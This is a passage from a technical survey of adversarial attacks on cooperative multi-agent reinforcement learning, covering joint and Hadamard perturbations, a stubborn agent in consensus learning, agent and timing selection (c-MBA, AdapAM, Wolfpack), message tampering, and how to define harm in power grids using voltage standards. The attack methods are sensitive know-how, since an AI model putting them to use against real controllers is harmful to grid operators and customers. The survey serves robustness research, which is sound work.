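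A separate test of the attack's settings suggests that the averages are not very stable. With two compromised agents and the default settings, the reward-critic version reached a cost of 15.1 against WCMASAC in that test, but 21.5 in the main comparison for what appears to be the same case. The simpler attack on predicted reward scored 14.3 in the main comparison, so the reward-critic version's lead could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points.

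None of this isolates the benefit of joint optimisation. The attack on predicted cost already passes all the compromised agents' actions through one shared critic, so it is also a joint attack and can avoid cancellation. To measure the benefit, one would have to choose each agent's target separately with the same critic, combine the targets and compare their effect with that of jointly chosen targets. Zhu and colleagues don't report this experiment or measured values of the coupling term.

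Another task gives weak evidence of cancellation. Six agents control the joints of one running robot, which incurs a cost when it comes too close to a moving obstacle. Under the MinMax Attack, this cost rose as the number of compromised agents increased from one to several. It was lower under the deviation attack and rose less consistently. Partial cancellation would produce this pattern, but the robot may instead have met fewer obstacles because it hardly moved. The deviation attack often made the reward collapse when it compromised more agents.

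### How much resistance to assume

In a simulated intersection with six cars, Zhu and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the strength of the response that the attacker expects. The attack caused the highest cost when $\alpha$ was between 0.04 and 0.06. They take this as support for having the attacker expect a moderate response.

However, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 allows each benign agent to change its action by only a twentieth of the action's standard deviation, which is much less than the ordinary randomness in a benign car's driving. A response this small could offset very little of an attack, so it may benefit the attacker in another way, for instance by steering the search away from places where the critic's estimates are unreliable.

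The experiment also had only one compromised car, yet Zhu and colleagues report that choosing target actions "jointly" still increased the cost. With one compromised agent there is nothing to coordinate, so the increase must come from another feature of the method, probably the split into two stages.

They also checked whether benign cars respond as the attack predicts, by comparing the predicted direction of the response with the actual change in the cars' actions at the next step. The two were closer when the attack modelled resistance, especially in episodes with a high cost. This suggests that the prediction contains some information. But cars that come close to one another brake with or without an attack, and a change in the predicted direction may be too small or too late to prevent a violation.

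### When disagreement is the harm

Opposite changes cancel only if the harm depends on their sum. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are robots carrying a tray, which tips when one side is higher than the other. The harm is then the difference between their changes, which is 2.0 for changes of −1.0 and +1.0, and 0.2 for changes of +0.8 and +1.0. The first pair is the separate deviation attack, which did no harm to the voltage but is the best possible attack on the tray.

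Andam and colleagues used this principle to build an attack for an attacker who can alter observations but not read them. In their example, two agents must catch an object together, and they fail if false observations send them in different directions. Opposite directions would separate two agents most, but three or more directions can't all be opposite to one another, so the attack uses perpendicular ones.

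The construction uses a *Hadamard matrix*, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. Each agent's perturbation is a different row multiplied by the budget $\epsilon$. With $n$ agents and perturbations of length $\ell$, any two perturbations are $\sqrt{2}\,\ell$ apart, and the sum of all $n$ has length $\sqrt{n}\,\ell$. Identical perturbations would have a larger sum, of length $n\ell$, but the distance between them would be zero.

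In the foraging and warehouse tasks, this attack consistently did more damage than the most harmful of several kinds of random noise with the same budget. In StarCraft II, it did barely more damage than noise on three of six maps. This may be because random sign patterns are almost perpendicular anyway when observations are long. With 105 entries, as on one of those maps, the typical cosine between two random patterns is about 0.1.

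This can't be the whole explanation, since the attack also beat noise in warehouse tasks with up to 351 entries. The attack's consistency over time may also matter. The method for building the matrix always produces the same rows, so an attacker who keeps them pushes each observation in a constant direction. Most of the tested noise changes direction from step to step, so its effects can cancel over time. The experiments don't separate the effect of disagreement between agents from that of a constant error.

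### One stubborn agent in a network that averages

In *consensus-based learning*, a team learns without a central trainer. Each agent has a private reward, estimates the team's average reward and future value, and repeatedly averages its estimates with those of its neighbours. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, prove that the honest majority doesn't dilute a single attacker's influence. Their attack takes place during training, unlike the others described here, but it shows that averaging doesn't guarantee cancellation.

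The attacker controls one agent, which sends its estimates to the others as usual but ignores theirs. Suppose this stubborn agent holds the value 10 and four honest agents start at 0. If all five averaged, they would agree on 2. But if only the honest agents average, each with equal weight on all five values, their common value $x$ follows

$$x_{k+1} = \frac{4x_k + 10}{5}.$$

The gap between the honest agents and 10 shrinks by a fifth in every round. They are at 8.9 after ten rounds and 9.9 after twenty. Adding honest agents only slows this down. With 99 of them, the gap shrinks by 1 per cent per round and still goes to zero.

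In the full algorithm, honest agents also learn from their own rewards, which pulls their estimates away from the attacker's. The convergence proof requires learning steps that shrink towards zero, while the averaging continues at full strength, so this pull eventually becomes negligible. All agents end up with the estimates that would be correct if the attacker's reward were the team's reward. Each agent then improves its policy using these estimates, so the network maximises the attacker's objective, at least locally and as far as the approximations allow.

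The proof covers estimates that are linear in a fixed set of features. Figura and colleagues also tested neural networks on a task in which five agents had to reach assigned positions on a 6 × 6 grid without colliding. Without an attacker, all five learned to do so nearly optimally. When one agent was stubborn, it learned to reach its own position and the other four performed poorly.

Later methods replace the plain average. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021), each honest agent discards the most extreme values among its neighbours' messages. This bounds the attacker's influence if the network has enough connections and each honest agent has only a limited number of compromised neighbours. An attacker can still have some influence by sending biased values that are not extreme enough to be discarded.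 The size of the remaining error is generally hard to determine, according to *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026).

Lee and Panagou's own method recovers exactly the result the network would reach without an attack, under linear approximation and a suitable pattern of connections. Agents pass on their neighbours' messages, so each agent can compare several copies of the same message and detect altered ones. The method works only if the attacker corrupts a limited number of transmissions and every agent follows the rules. It would not stop the stubborn agent, since all copies of its message would agree.

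## Which agents and which moments make an attack stronger?

In most of the attacks described so far, the researchers picked the compromised agents in advance and let the attacker act at every step. An attacker who can reach many agents, but may alter only a few of them for a limited time, has a wider problem to solve:

$$\max_{\mathcal{C},\,\mathcal{T},\,\delta}\; F(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{T}, \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{C}| \le m,\;\; |\mathcal{T}| \le k,\;\; \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

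Here $F$ is the harm, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of compromised agents, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of attacked time steps and $\delta$ stands for the perturbations.

The attacker can't find the most harmful group of agents by ranking them one at a time. Suppose generators 1 and 2 supply the same line and generator 3 is the reserve. Attacking generator 1 or 2 alone trips the line and causes 5 units of harm, while attacking generator 3 alone causes 1. Attacking 1 and 2 together trips the same line and causes perhaps 6. Attacking generator 3 with either of the others trips the line when no reserve is available and causes 12. Ranking the generators individually would therefore select 1 and 2, the least harmful pair.

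The effects of attacks at different moments combine in the same way, since a relay may ignore one bad reading but react to two in a row. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. There are only 45 ways to choose two agents out of ten, but about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 steps out of 100.

### Steering towards a failure state

c-MBA is an early method that chooses which agents to attack. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first attack on cooperative teams to use a learned model of the environment. The attacker has the agents' policies but no critic. The paper defines harm as closeness to a *failure state*, a state in which the team performs badly.

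The attacker first records how the environment moves from one state to the next. Some of the recordings come from the trained team and some from random actions, so that the data also cover unusual behaviour. A neural network $f$ then learns to predict the next state from the current state and the joint action. During the attack, the attacker solves this problem at every step:

$$\min_{\delta}\; d\big(f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big), \qquad a_{i,t} = \pi_i(o_{i,t} + \delta_i)$$

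The perturbation $\delta_i$ is zero for benign agents and stays within the budget for the others, and $d$ measures distance. Projected gradient descent adjusts the observations using the gradient of this distance, computed back through the model and the policies. The attacker specifies a target state for the system rather than a target action, and the search finds false observations that move the system toward that state.

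For the simulated robots in their tests, Pham and colleagues set some failure states by hand. They used a torso height of zero for a two-legged walker and a forward speed of zero for a running robot called HalfCheetah. They also proposed a method for attackers who don't understand the state well enough to do this. It picks the state that followed the recorded transition with the lowest reward. On the robots, the states chosen this way matched or beat the hand-set ones, possibly because the system can reach any state that has been recorded. A weakness of the method is that the lowest reward in a single step may come from a costly action or from a stumble that the robot easily recovers from.

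With one compromised agent and a budget of 0.05, c-MBA reduced the reward of a four-legged robot, Ant, by 66 per cent more on average than an adaptation of Lin and colleagues' two-step attack. The reduction was about six times that of Gaussian noise and nine times that of uniform noise. c-MBA's dynamics model did not need to be accurate. A version trained on 200,000 transitions had a prediction error of 0.79, compared with 0.33 for the best model and 1.24 for an untrained network, yet the attack was similarly strong. The attacker only needs to know roughly in which direction a change of action moves the next state. The two-step attack's adversarial policy took a million steps to train and applied to one agent, whereas a single dynamics model can be used to attack any of them.

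The method did less well in a navigation task with three agents. It was only slightly better than random noise when two agents were compromised, and clearly better only when all three were.

### How c-MBA selects agents

An exact selection would need a yes-or-no variable for every agent, which rules out gradient methods. Pham and colleagues replace these variables with a network $W$ that gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1. The weight scales the agent's perturbation:

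$$a_{i,t} = \pi_i\big(o_{i,t} + W_i(s_t)\,\delta_i\big)$$

Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the perturbations together. After the last round, the attacker perturbs only the agents with the highest weights. A second version then computes new perturbations for the chosen agents at full strength, and it did at least as well as the first. The selection requires access to all agents' observations, even if the attacker alters only one agent's.

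Pham and colleagues tested the learned selection of agents on a HalfCheetah in which six agents each control one joint. With a budget of 0.05, it caused a reduction in team reward 33 per cent larger than a fixed choice of agents did, 35 per cent larger than a greedy choice and 80 per cent larger than a random one.

At every step, the greedy attacker tries each possible set of agents and selects the one whose predicted next state is closest to failure. This takes far more computation than always attacking the same joint but, surprisingly, gained nothing. The difference was larger on Ant, where learned selection reduced the reward by up to 30 per cent more than a fixed choice and up to 486 per cent more than a greedy one.

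### Why the best choice at each step can lose

Like an attacker guided by a one-step value estimate, the greedy attacker is short-sighted, and here that also affects which agent it chooses. Suppose an attack on a robot's rear joint lowers its speed by 2 at the next step, after which the robot recovers. An attack on the front joint lowers the speed by only 1 but also tilts the body. If the attack continues, the tilt grows and the loss of speed rises to 2, then 3, and so on. The greedy attacker compares 2 with 1 at every step and always picks the rear joint, for a total loss of 20 over ten steps, whereas attacking the front joint every time would give a total loss of 55.

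Switching between agents can also waste effort, because each agent has time to recover while the attacker targets another. Attacking the same agents throughout happens to avoid this. The fixed choice in these comparisons may also have benefited from hindsight, since Pham and colleagues report results for the best fixed agents, which an attacker could identify only by trying them all.

This doesn't explain why learned selection did better than greedy selection. Both are designed to minimise the same one-step distance, and the greedy attacker checks every set of agents, so the learned method should not find a better set except by luck in the search. Its advantage must come from something the distance doesn't measure, possibly persistence in its choice of agents. The published procedure restarts the perturbation at each time step but lists no restart for the selection network. If the network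 carries over between steps, its choice of agents changes slowly, and the attack keeps some of the benefit of a fixed choice.

### Choosing the agent and its action together

A different shortcut is to search over agents and harmful actions at the same time, using a prediction of long-run reward. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that one agent's poor action need not make the team fail. Their attacker looks for

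$$\min_{\mathcal{C},\, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{C}}}\; Q\big(s, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{C}}, \mathbf{a}_{-\mathcal{C}}\big),$$

the group of agents and the joint action of that group with the lowest predicted team reward, given what the other agents are doing.

They train a new critic to estimate $Q$ on the finished team instead of reusing the values from the team's training, because QMIX's values assume that every agent picks its best action. Some agents take random actions while the critic trains, so that it has data on mistakes as well. The search uses *differential evolution*. It begins with 400 random candidates, each a list of agents and actions, and creates new ones by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate is kept if its predicted reward is lower. This works with discrete actions and needs no gradient, and the attacker can change the number of compromised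 agents from one step to the next without retraining. However, agent numbers are only labels, so the difference between agent 7 and agent 3 is meaningless, and the method is probably little better than random search at choosing agents.

AdapAM, from *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026), instead learns which agent to attack and which action to target. Its policy observes the full state and uses one network to pick a single agent, then a second to pick a target action for that agent. The policy's reward is the negative of the team reward.

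To induce the target action without the team's weights, the attacker trains a *proxy* for each agent. The proxy imitates the agent's recorded behaviour while a second network tries to tell the two apart. The attacker then searches for the false observation $\tilde{o}$ that minimises

$$\|o - \tilde{o}\| + \max\Big(\max_{a \neq \tilde{a}} Z(a \mid \tilde{o}) - Z(\tilde{a} \mid \tilde{o}),\; 0\Big),$$

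where $Z$ is the proxy's score for an action and $\tilde{a}$ is the target. The second term vanishes once the target has the highest score, and the first keeps the change small.

In the published algorithm, the selection policy trains with this perturbation step in place. If the real agent ignores a false observation, the attacker's reward stays low, and the policy learns to choose something else. AdapAM should therefore be less likely to choose targets that small perturbations can't induce. Such choices weakened Lin and colleagues' attack.

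Chen and colleagues compared it with other attacks that also acted at every step. The figures are the win rates of QMIX teams in StarCraft II, in per cent, under AdapAM and three of these attacks:

| Map | No attack | AdapAM | Noise for all agents | Full control of one fixed agent | False observations for one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| 8m | 100 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 32 |
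| bane_vs_bane | 100 | 22 | 16 | 36 | 43 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94 | 28 | 23 | 39 | 47 |

Li and colleagues' Adversarial Minority Influence is the attack with full control, and Lin and colleagues' method is the one that gives false observations to a fixed agent. The comparison with Adversarial Minority Influence is the most useful for judging the effect of agent selection. False observations give AdapAM no more control over any single agent than full control would, yet AdapAM did more damage on every map. Its ability to switch agents therefore probably explains much of its lead, although the two attacks also learn differently.

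On the two maps with the largest teams, adding noise to every agent did more damage than AdapAM, which targets one agent. One agent is a small part of a team of 27. The noise was also larger, with a maximum change of 0.39 per entry on the biggest map, compared with 0.19 for AdapAM.

AdapAM alters one agent at a time, but it may alter every agent over a whole battle, so the attacker needs access to all their sensors. An intruder with access to a single node, the case that Lin and colleagues considered, could not use it. The attack is "black-box" only in the sense that the attacker doesn't need the team's weights. The attacker still has to see the reward and the full state and train in the environment.

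### Striking the agents that help

In the methods above, the attacker learns or predicts the effect of compensation as part of the environment but does not target it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does target it. Its attacker knows the team's value networks and can replace agents' actions. It first forces a randomly chosen agent to take the action with the lowest team value. For the next three steps, it does the same to the teammates most likely to help that agent.

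To find these helpers, the attacker computes how the teammates' values would shift in a single learning step after the first strike:

$$\tilde{Q}_j = Q_j - \alpha\, \frac{\partial}{\partial Q_j}\Big[Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the loss of team value caused by the strike, $\mathbf{a}$ is the normal joint action, $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action after the strike, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The attacker turns each teammate's old and new values into probabilities with a soft-max, measures the KL divergence between them, and selects the teammates with the largest divergence. The learning step is hypothetical because the deployed agents no longer learn and can respond only to what they observe, so the shift is an estimate of which teammates would help.

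The formula is closely related to the cross terms between agents. If the strike lowers the score of agent $i$ by a small amount $\Delta_i$, the derivative is approximately

$$\Delta_i\, \frac{\partial^2 Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i\, \partial Q_j}.$$

It is large for teammates whose contribution to the team value depends strongly on what happens to agent $i$.

In one battle on the map MMM, for example, the first strike forced a marine forward into enemy fire. When the attacker then struck the four agents with the most similar observations, the team's medical unit healed the marine and another unit shielded it. When the attacker instead used the value shifts to choose its targets, it struck the medical unit, the shielding unit and two units firing at the marine's attackers, and the marine died.

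The attacker also plans when to begin. It uses a sequence model to predict future states and observations, then estimates the total loss of team value if the four-step attack started at each of the next 20 steps. A soft-max turns these estimates into probabilities, and the attack begins immediately with the probability assigned to the current step. For example, if the estimated loss is 2 now and 1 at each of the other 19 steps, the probability of starting now is 28 per cent at the paper's default temperature of 0.5. It would be 5 per cent if the attacker ignored the estimates. At a temperature of 0.1, the attack would almost certainly start now.

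The comparison attack in the next table is a mixture of learned attackers that each strike one agent at a time. Both attacks may act at the same number of time steps. The figures are win rates of QMIX teams, in per cent:

| Map | Helpers struck | No attack | Single-agent attack | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 99.2 | 66.5 | 31.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 99.2 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 98.0 | 54.0 | 39.8 |
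| 8m | 3 | 97.6 | 71.2 | 11.4 |
| 1c3s5z | 4 | 99.1 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| MMM | 4 | 99.2 | 70.6 | 10.4 |
| Average | | 98.7 | 69.6 | 39.4 |

The averages overstate the benefit of choosing the right agents, because the attacks are limited by the number of time steps and not by the number of altered actions. With four helpers, one Wolfpack attack can replace 13 actions in four steps, while the single-agent attack can replace four. The two attacks both alter one agent at a time only on the maps 3m and 3s_vs_3z. Wolfpack did far more damage than the single-agent attack on 3m and less on 3s_vs_3z.

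Better evidence for the selection comes from tests on 8m and MMM that changed one component at a time. Choosing helpers by value shift did more damage than choosing the agents with the most similar observations, and planned timing did more than random timing. But choosing the first agent by lowest team value made little difference.

Value decomposition networks, the older method, add up the agents' scores, so the loss of team value depends only on the struck agent's score. The derivative is then zero for every teammate, and the published formula can't rank them. Wolfpack still cut the average win rate of these teams from 95.6 to 44.1 per cent, while the single-agent attack cut it to 73.8. Unless the code uses a different rule, the extra damage to these teams came from timing and from striking several agents at once. The paper also uses the attack to train more robust teams, a method it calls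 WALL.

### When a changed action changes nothing

An attacker who alters messages must choose which messages to change, for which recipient, and when. Standen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two things such an attack must achieve, *success*, which means changing the recipient's action, and *impact*, which is the effect of that change on the team. The two can conflict because harmful actions are often the hardest to induce.

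They propose two loss functions that make this trade-off differently. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ when the attacker applies a soft-max to the recipient's scores, and let $D(a)$ be the gap between the score of $a$ and the best score. The *maximum loss* and the *weighted loss*, both of which the attacker maximises, are

$$L_{\max} = \log p(a_{\text{worst}}), \qquad L_{w} = \frac{\sum_a D(a)\,\log p(a)}{\sum_a D(a)}.$$

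The first objective targets only the worst action, which somewhat lowers the chance of success. The second rewards every harmful action in proportion to its gap. If three actions have gaps of 0, 4 and 6, the weighted loss is highest when their probabilities are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the attacker will accept the second-worst action when it cannot induce the worst.

Standen and colleagues also use the gradient of the loss to choose which messages to alter, which recipient to target and when to attack. They score each message by adding up the absolute values of the gradient over its entries, and select the messages with the highest scores. They target the recipient whose selected messages have the highest combined score, and attack when that combined score exceeds a threshold. This method requires white-box access but no training of an adversarial policy.

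They compared this approach with rules that choose the recipient and the moment from the agents' scores alone, such as the gap between the highest and lowest score. One task was a traffic simulation in which up to 20 cars cross four junctions, share their observations and can only stop or go. The attacker altered messages at about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time steps. The reward without an attack was −28.2, and each collision cost 10:

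| Rule for choosing recipient and moment | Actions changed, at 50% | Reward at 25% | Reward at 50% | Reward at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of maximum loss | 99% | −152.2 | −218.4 | −177.6 |
| Gradient of weighted loss | 99% | −169.8 | −210.6 | −190.4 |
| Gap between highest and lowest score | 96% | −110.5 | −188.7 | −261.1 |
| Highest score | 100% | −68.8 | −58.0 | −43.6 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest score | 100% | −29.1 | −29.4 | −29.2 |

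The last rule changed the action at every attacked step but had almost no effect on the traffic, evidently because it selected moments when a car could stop or go without consequence. It would have ranked first under an attack objective that counted changed actions.

The differences in this task seem to come from the moments each loss selects. Every loss pushes the messages in the same direction, because with only two actions, lowering the chance of the best one raises the chance of the worst one. If $p$ is the probability of the best action, the gradient of the maximum loss is proportional to $p$, while the gradient of the ordinary untargeted loss is proportional to $1-p$. When a car is 99 per cent sure that it should stop, the maximum loss therefore has a gradient 99 times larger than the untargeted loss. The maximum loss favours moments when the agent is confident, which in traffic are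 likely to be the dangerous ones, while the untargeted loss favours moments when it is undecided. This fits a separate test in which the untargeted loss, with the same selection method, never brought the reward below about −32.

By the same reasoning, the maximum and weighted losses should be equivalent here, so the differences between the first two rows probably come from chance and the choice of thresholds.

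### More attacked steps, less harm

Both of Standen and colleagues' attacks did less damage in the traffic task when the attack rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent. Under the maximum loss, average collisions fell from 18.0 to 14.1. In a navigation task, two of the score-based rules also weakened at the highest rate. An attacker allowed, but not required, to attack more steps could never do worse, so these rules can't be choosing the most harmful steps.

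The extra attacks may undo some of the earlier ones. If one false message sends a car into a junction and the next holds another car back, the two cars may miss each other. Standen and colleagues point out that the attack changes the situations the agents encounter, which changes the gradients and scores used to decide when to attack next. A threshold set on normal traffic may then trigger attacks at poor moments.

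Some attacks helped the team. In the navigation task, where three agents have to meet at a landmark, the reward rose from 1.56 without an attack to about 2 under several attacks at the lowest rate. A wrong action can't improve a team that already acts optimally, so these agents had learned a suboptimal policy, and the false messages occasionally led them to better actions. Every attack that relies on the agents' own value estimates has this weakness, because the action an agent scores lowest may not be the worst.

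The effect of the attacks also depended on how the agents communicated. Against a second set of teams, whose agents had learned to send one of four fixed signals, the gradient-based attacks almost never changed a car's action in the large traffic task. Across both kinds of communication, altering the messages with the largest gradients did at least as much damage as altering random ones in 29 of 30 scenarios.

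### Making agents see different worlds

An attacker who cannot access rewards, values or policies can still target coordination. *Misalign*, an attack by Andam and colleagues that uses only observations, relies on the overlap between teammates' observations. In StarCraft II, for example, units win by concentrating fire on the weakest enemy. If one unit sees enemy A as the weakest and another sees enemy B, they split their fire, even though each acts sensibly given what it sees.

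With $f$ as the network that predicts each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big\| f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\|_2^2$$

This new kind of deviation objective measures how far the agents' views are from one another, while the usual kind measures how far an action is from normal. It has the same weakness, because the attacker can't tell which disagreements are useful. A contradiction about a distant wall raises the error as much as one about an enemy's health.

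Even so, Misalign was nearly as strong as a white-box attack on two of six StarCraft II maps. The white-box attack's objective was only to make the normal action less likely, so a stronger objective might have widened the gap. When agents saw little of their surroundings, $f$ had less to learn from, and in several foraging and warehouse tasks the fixed perpendicular patterns of the Hadamard attack did as well or better.

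The same network can choose which agents to attack. If the attacker may alter only $m$ agents, the network picks those whose observations are *easiest* to predict, on the theory that they hold the information the team shares. Andam and colleagues tested this by keeping the Hadamard perturbations and comparing agents chosen by the network with agents chosen at random. In one foraging task, where three agents had to pick up food together and the attacker altered two of them, choosing by prediction error lowered the team's return by 33 to 58 percentage points more than random choice did, depending on the budget. The average advantage over random choice was 11.5 points in foraging tasks and about 6 in warehouse and StarCraft II tasks, and in some settings random choice was slightly better. Unlike the comparisons for AdapAM and Wolfpack, this one changes only which agents the attacker alters,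 so it is fairly direct evidence that the choice matters.

Andam and colleagues also measured how long the foraging team took. At the largest attack budget, episodes in one task lasted almost four times as long as without an attack, although at small budgets a few tasks finished up to 10 per cent sooner. They argue that an attacker with little access may be unable to stop a team but can still delay it, which makes the team use more energy and computation.

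## How should harm to a physical system be defined?

Whether a delay counts as harm depends on what the team is for. Robots that take four times as long to fetch a box can be acceptable in a warehouse, but firefighting drones that arrive late may be useless. An engineer testing a physical system has to decide which failures matter and express them as a number that an attack can maximise.

### From a failure to an objective

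This takes five steps:

1. Name the failure as an event. "Poor voltage" is too vague, but "a generator disconnects" and "a customer's refrigerator burns out" are events, and each needs its own measure.
2. Choose a physical quantity that shows whether the event has happened or how close it is. For the generator this is the voltage at its terminals, and for the refrigerator it is the voltage at the customer's connection. Either way, it must be the true voltage, not a reading that the attacker may have falsified.
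3. Set a threshold and a duration, because equipment often survives a brief excursion that would damage it within an hour.
4. Combine the values from all places and times into one number, for example by adding them up or taking the largest.
5. State the attacker's limits: which agents it can reach, how far it can change their observations, for how long and with what knowledge.

In *Adversarial Attacks to Distributed Voltage Control in Power Distribution Networks with DERs*, Ju and Lin define a physical objective directly. Their attacker controls a limited number of devices, such as solar inverters, and tries to cause the largest possible voltage disruption at one target *bus*, a point where lines, generators or loads connect. Each device's reactive power must stay within a fixed range; otherwise, the possible disruption would have no maximum.

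In Ju and Lin's model, the uncompromised devices follow a simple control rule instead of a learned policy. They show that an attacker can exploit these devices' response to double the disruption. The voltage at the target bus reflects this added disruption, which a measure of only the compromised devices' actions would miss.

### Published limits for voltage

Engineers often express a voltage as a multiple of its nominal value, so 1.05 means 5 per cent above nominal. Published standards set separate limits for customers' equipment and for generators.

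The American standard for customers' voltage limits is ANSI C84.1. The Rural Utilities Service's *Voltage Levels on Rural Electric Distribution Systems* (2012) gives the values from the 2011 edition. Most supply voltages should stay within Range A, which is 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt system, or 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal voltage. Range B, from 110 to 127 volts, or about 0.92 to 1.06 times nominal, is acceptable for limited periods. Outside Range B, many types of equipment may stop working or be seriously damaged. A newer edition, ANSI (2020), is marked R2025.

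These limits apply to the average voltage over ten minutes. An attack that raises a voltage from 1.00 to 1.08 must therefore last 6 minutes and 15 seconds out of the ten to bring the average to 1.05. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2017), modern customer meters can supply the size, duration and frequency of such excursions.

For small generators connected to local networks, the standard 1547-2018 from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, sets the voltages at which a generator must *trip*, meaning that it stops supplying power and does not immediately return. The table gives the default limits and the time within which the generator must trip:

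| Category | Above 1.20 | Above 1.10 | Low voltage | Very low voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.16 s | 2 s | below 0.70: 2 s | below 0.45: 0.16 s |
| II | 0.16 s | 2 s | below 0.70: 10 s | below 0.45: 0.16 s |
| III | 0.16 s | 13 s | below 0.88: 21 s | below 0.50: 2 s |

All types of generator can meet Category I, while Category III is for grids that depend heavily on small generators. NREL, an American energy laboratory, explains in its summary of the standard that the default settings are mandatory unless the grid operator specifies others.

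An attack can count as harmful under one standard but not the other. If one voltage rises to 1.12 for three seconds, a generator in Category I or II must trip, but the ten-minute average rises by only 0.0006. If the voltage instead stays at 1.08 for an hour, no generator has to trip, but customers' equipment is at risk.

A measure of harm can also miss trips if it ignores how the standard treats duration and phases. IEEE requires a Category I or II generator to stay connected for at least one second when the voltage is between 1.10 and 1.15. Short disturbances close together count towards the same second, so two pulses of 0.6 seconds each can allow the generator to trip. A measure that requires one unbroken second would miss this. The standard also applies the high-voltage limits to the highest of the three phases, so a measure that averages the phases could miss a trip.

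Settings also change over time. NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019) compares the 2018 settings with those of 2003, when a generator had to disconnect within two seconds if the voltage fell below 0.88. A five-second dip to 0.80 would disconnect a generator with the 2003 settings but not one with the 2018 defaults. An attack's harm can depend on the age of the equipment, so anyone reporting a robustness test should state the settings assumed.

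### Four buses and two attacks

Suppose a grid has four buses with one generator each. Each bus voltage starts at 1.00 and has limits of 0.95 and 1.05. Attack A raises all four voltages by 0.03. Attack B raises one voltage by 0.08 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed deviation | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Summed squared deviation | 0.0036 | 0.0064 |
| Largest deviation | 0.03 | 0.08 |
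| Buses outside 0.95 to 1.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Generators that must trip | 0 | 0 |
| Team reward (0.20 without an attack) | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An attacker who maximises summed deviation prefers A, although only B breaks a limit. Squaring the deviations gives large ones more weight and ranks B higher, but this depends on the size of the grid. With eight buses, raising all of them by 0.03 gives a sum of squares of 0.0072, which ranks A above B again.

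The last row uses a reward for microgrids, small grids that can operate independently of the main one. Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, used it in 2023 to train the controllers they attacked. Each generator receives

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 0.05 - |1 - v_i| & \text{if } 0.95 \le v_i \le 1.05 \\ -|1 - v_i| & \text{if } 0.8 \le v_i < 0.95 \text{ or } 1.05 < v_i \le 1.2 \\ -20 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

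where $v_i$ is its output voltage. Without an attack, the four generators together score $4 \times 0.05 = 0.20$. Under A they score $4 \times (0.05 - 0.03) = 0.08$. Under B, three generators still earn 0.05 each and the fourth earns −0.08, for a total of 0.07. The reward therefore hardly distinguishes an attack that breaks a limit from one that doesn't.

A generator whose voltage leaves the limits loses its bonus of 0.05, so as long as all voltages stay between 0.8 and 1.2, an attack lowers the reward by the summed deviation plus 0.05 for each violation. That is 0.12 for A and 0.13 for B. With a fifth bus, A would lower the reward by 0.15 and B still by 0.13, so an attacker who minimises reward would choose A, which breaks no limit. The same happens on the original grid if the attacker can raise all four voltages by 0.04, which lowers the reward by 0.16. The penalty of −20 clearly distinguishes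 a collapse, but it applies only to voltages far outside the limits.

### Combining places and moments

Over a longer period, the ranking also depends on how the measure treats time. Let $d_i(t) = |v_i(t) - 1|$ be the deviation at bus $i$, $L$ the permitted deviation, $\Delta t$ the length of a time step and $D(t)$ the demand that has lost its supply. The main options are:

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
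|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\Delta t \sum_t \sum_i d_i(t)$ | Whether the deviation is spread out or concentrated |
| Maximum | $\max_{i,t}\, d_i(t)$ | Duration and number of places |
| Time outside limits | $\Delta t \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\max_i d_i(t) > L\big]$ | Size of the violation and number of places |
| Probability of failure | $\Pr(\text{failure before time } H)$ | Severity of the failure |
| Irreversible loss | $\Delta t \sum_t D(t)$ | Everything short of a loss of supply |

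The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is the end of the test.

Summing deviations suits damage that accumulates, such as wasted energy or wear. It is a poor measure of failures with a threshold, because many harmless deviations can outweigh a dangerous one. Using the maximum deviation avoids this problem but treats a one-millisecond spike the same as an hour at that voltage. Averaging over a fixed window before taking the maximum, as in the American voltage limits for customers, accounts for duration.

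*Time outside limits* is easy to explain to an operator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of it, the "controllable rate", to grade controllers. This is the share of time steps at which every bus voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. It doesn't measure how many buses are outside the limits or how far outside they are, so one bus at 1.051 lowers it as much as a hundred buses at 1.15.

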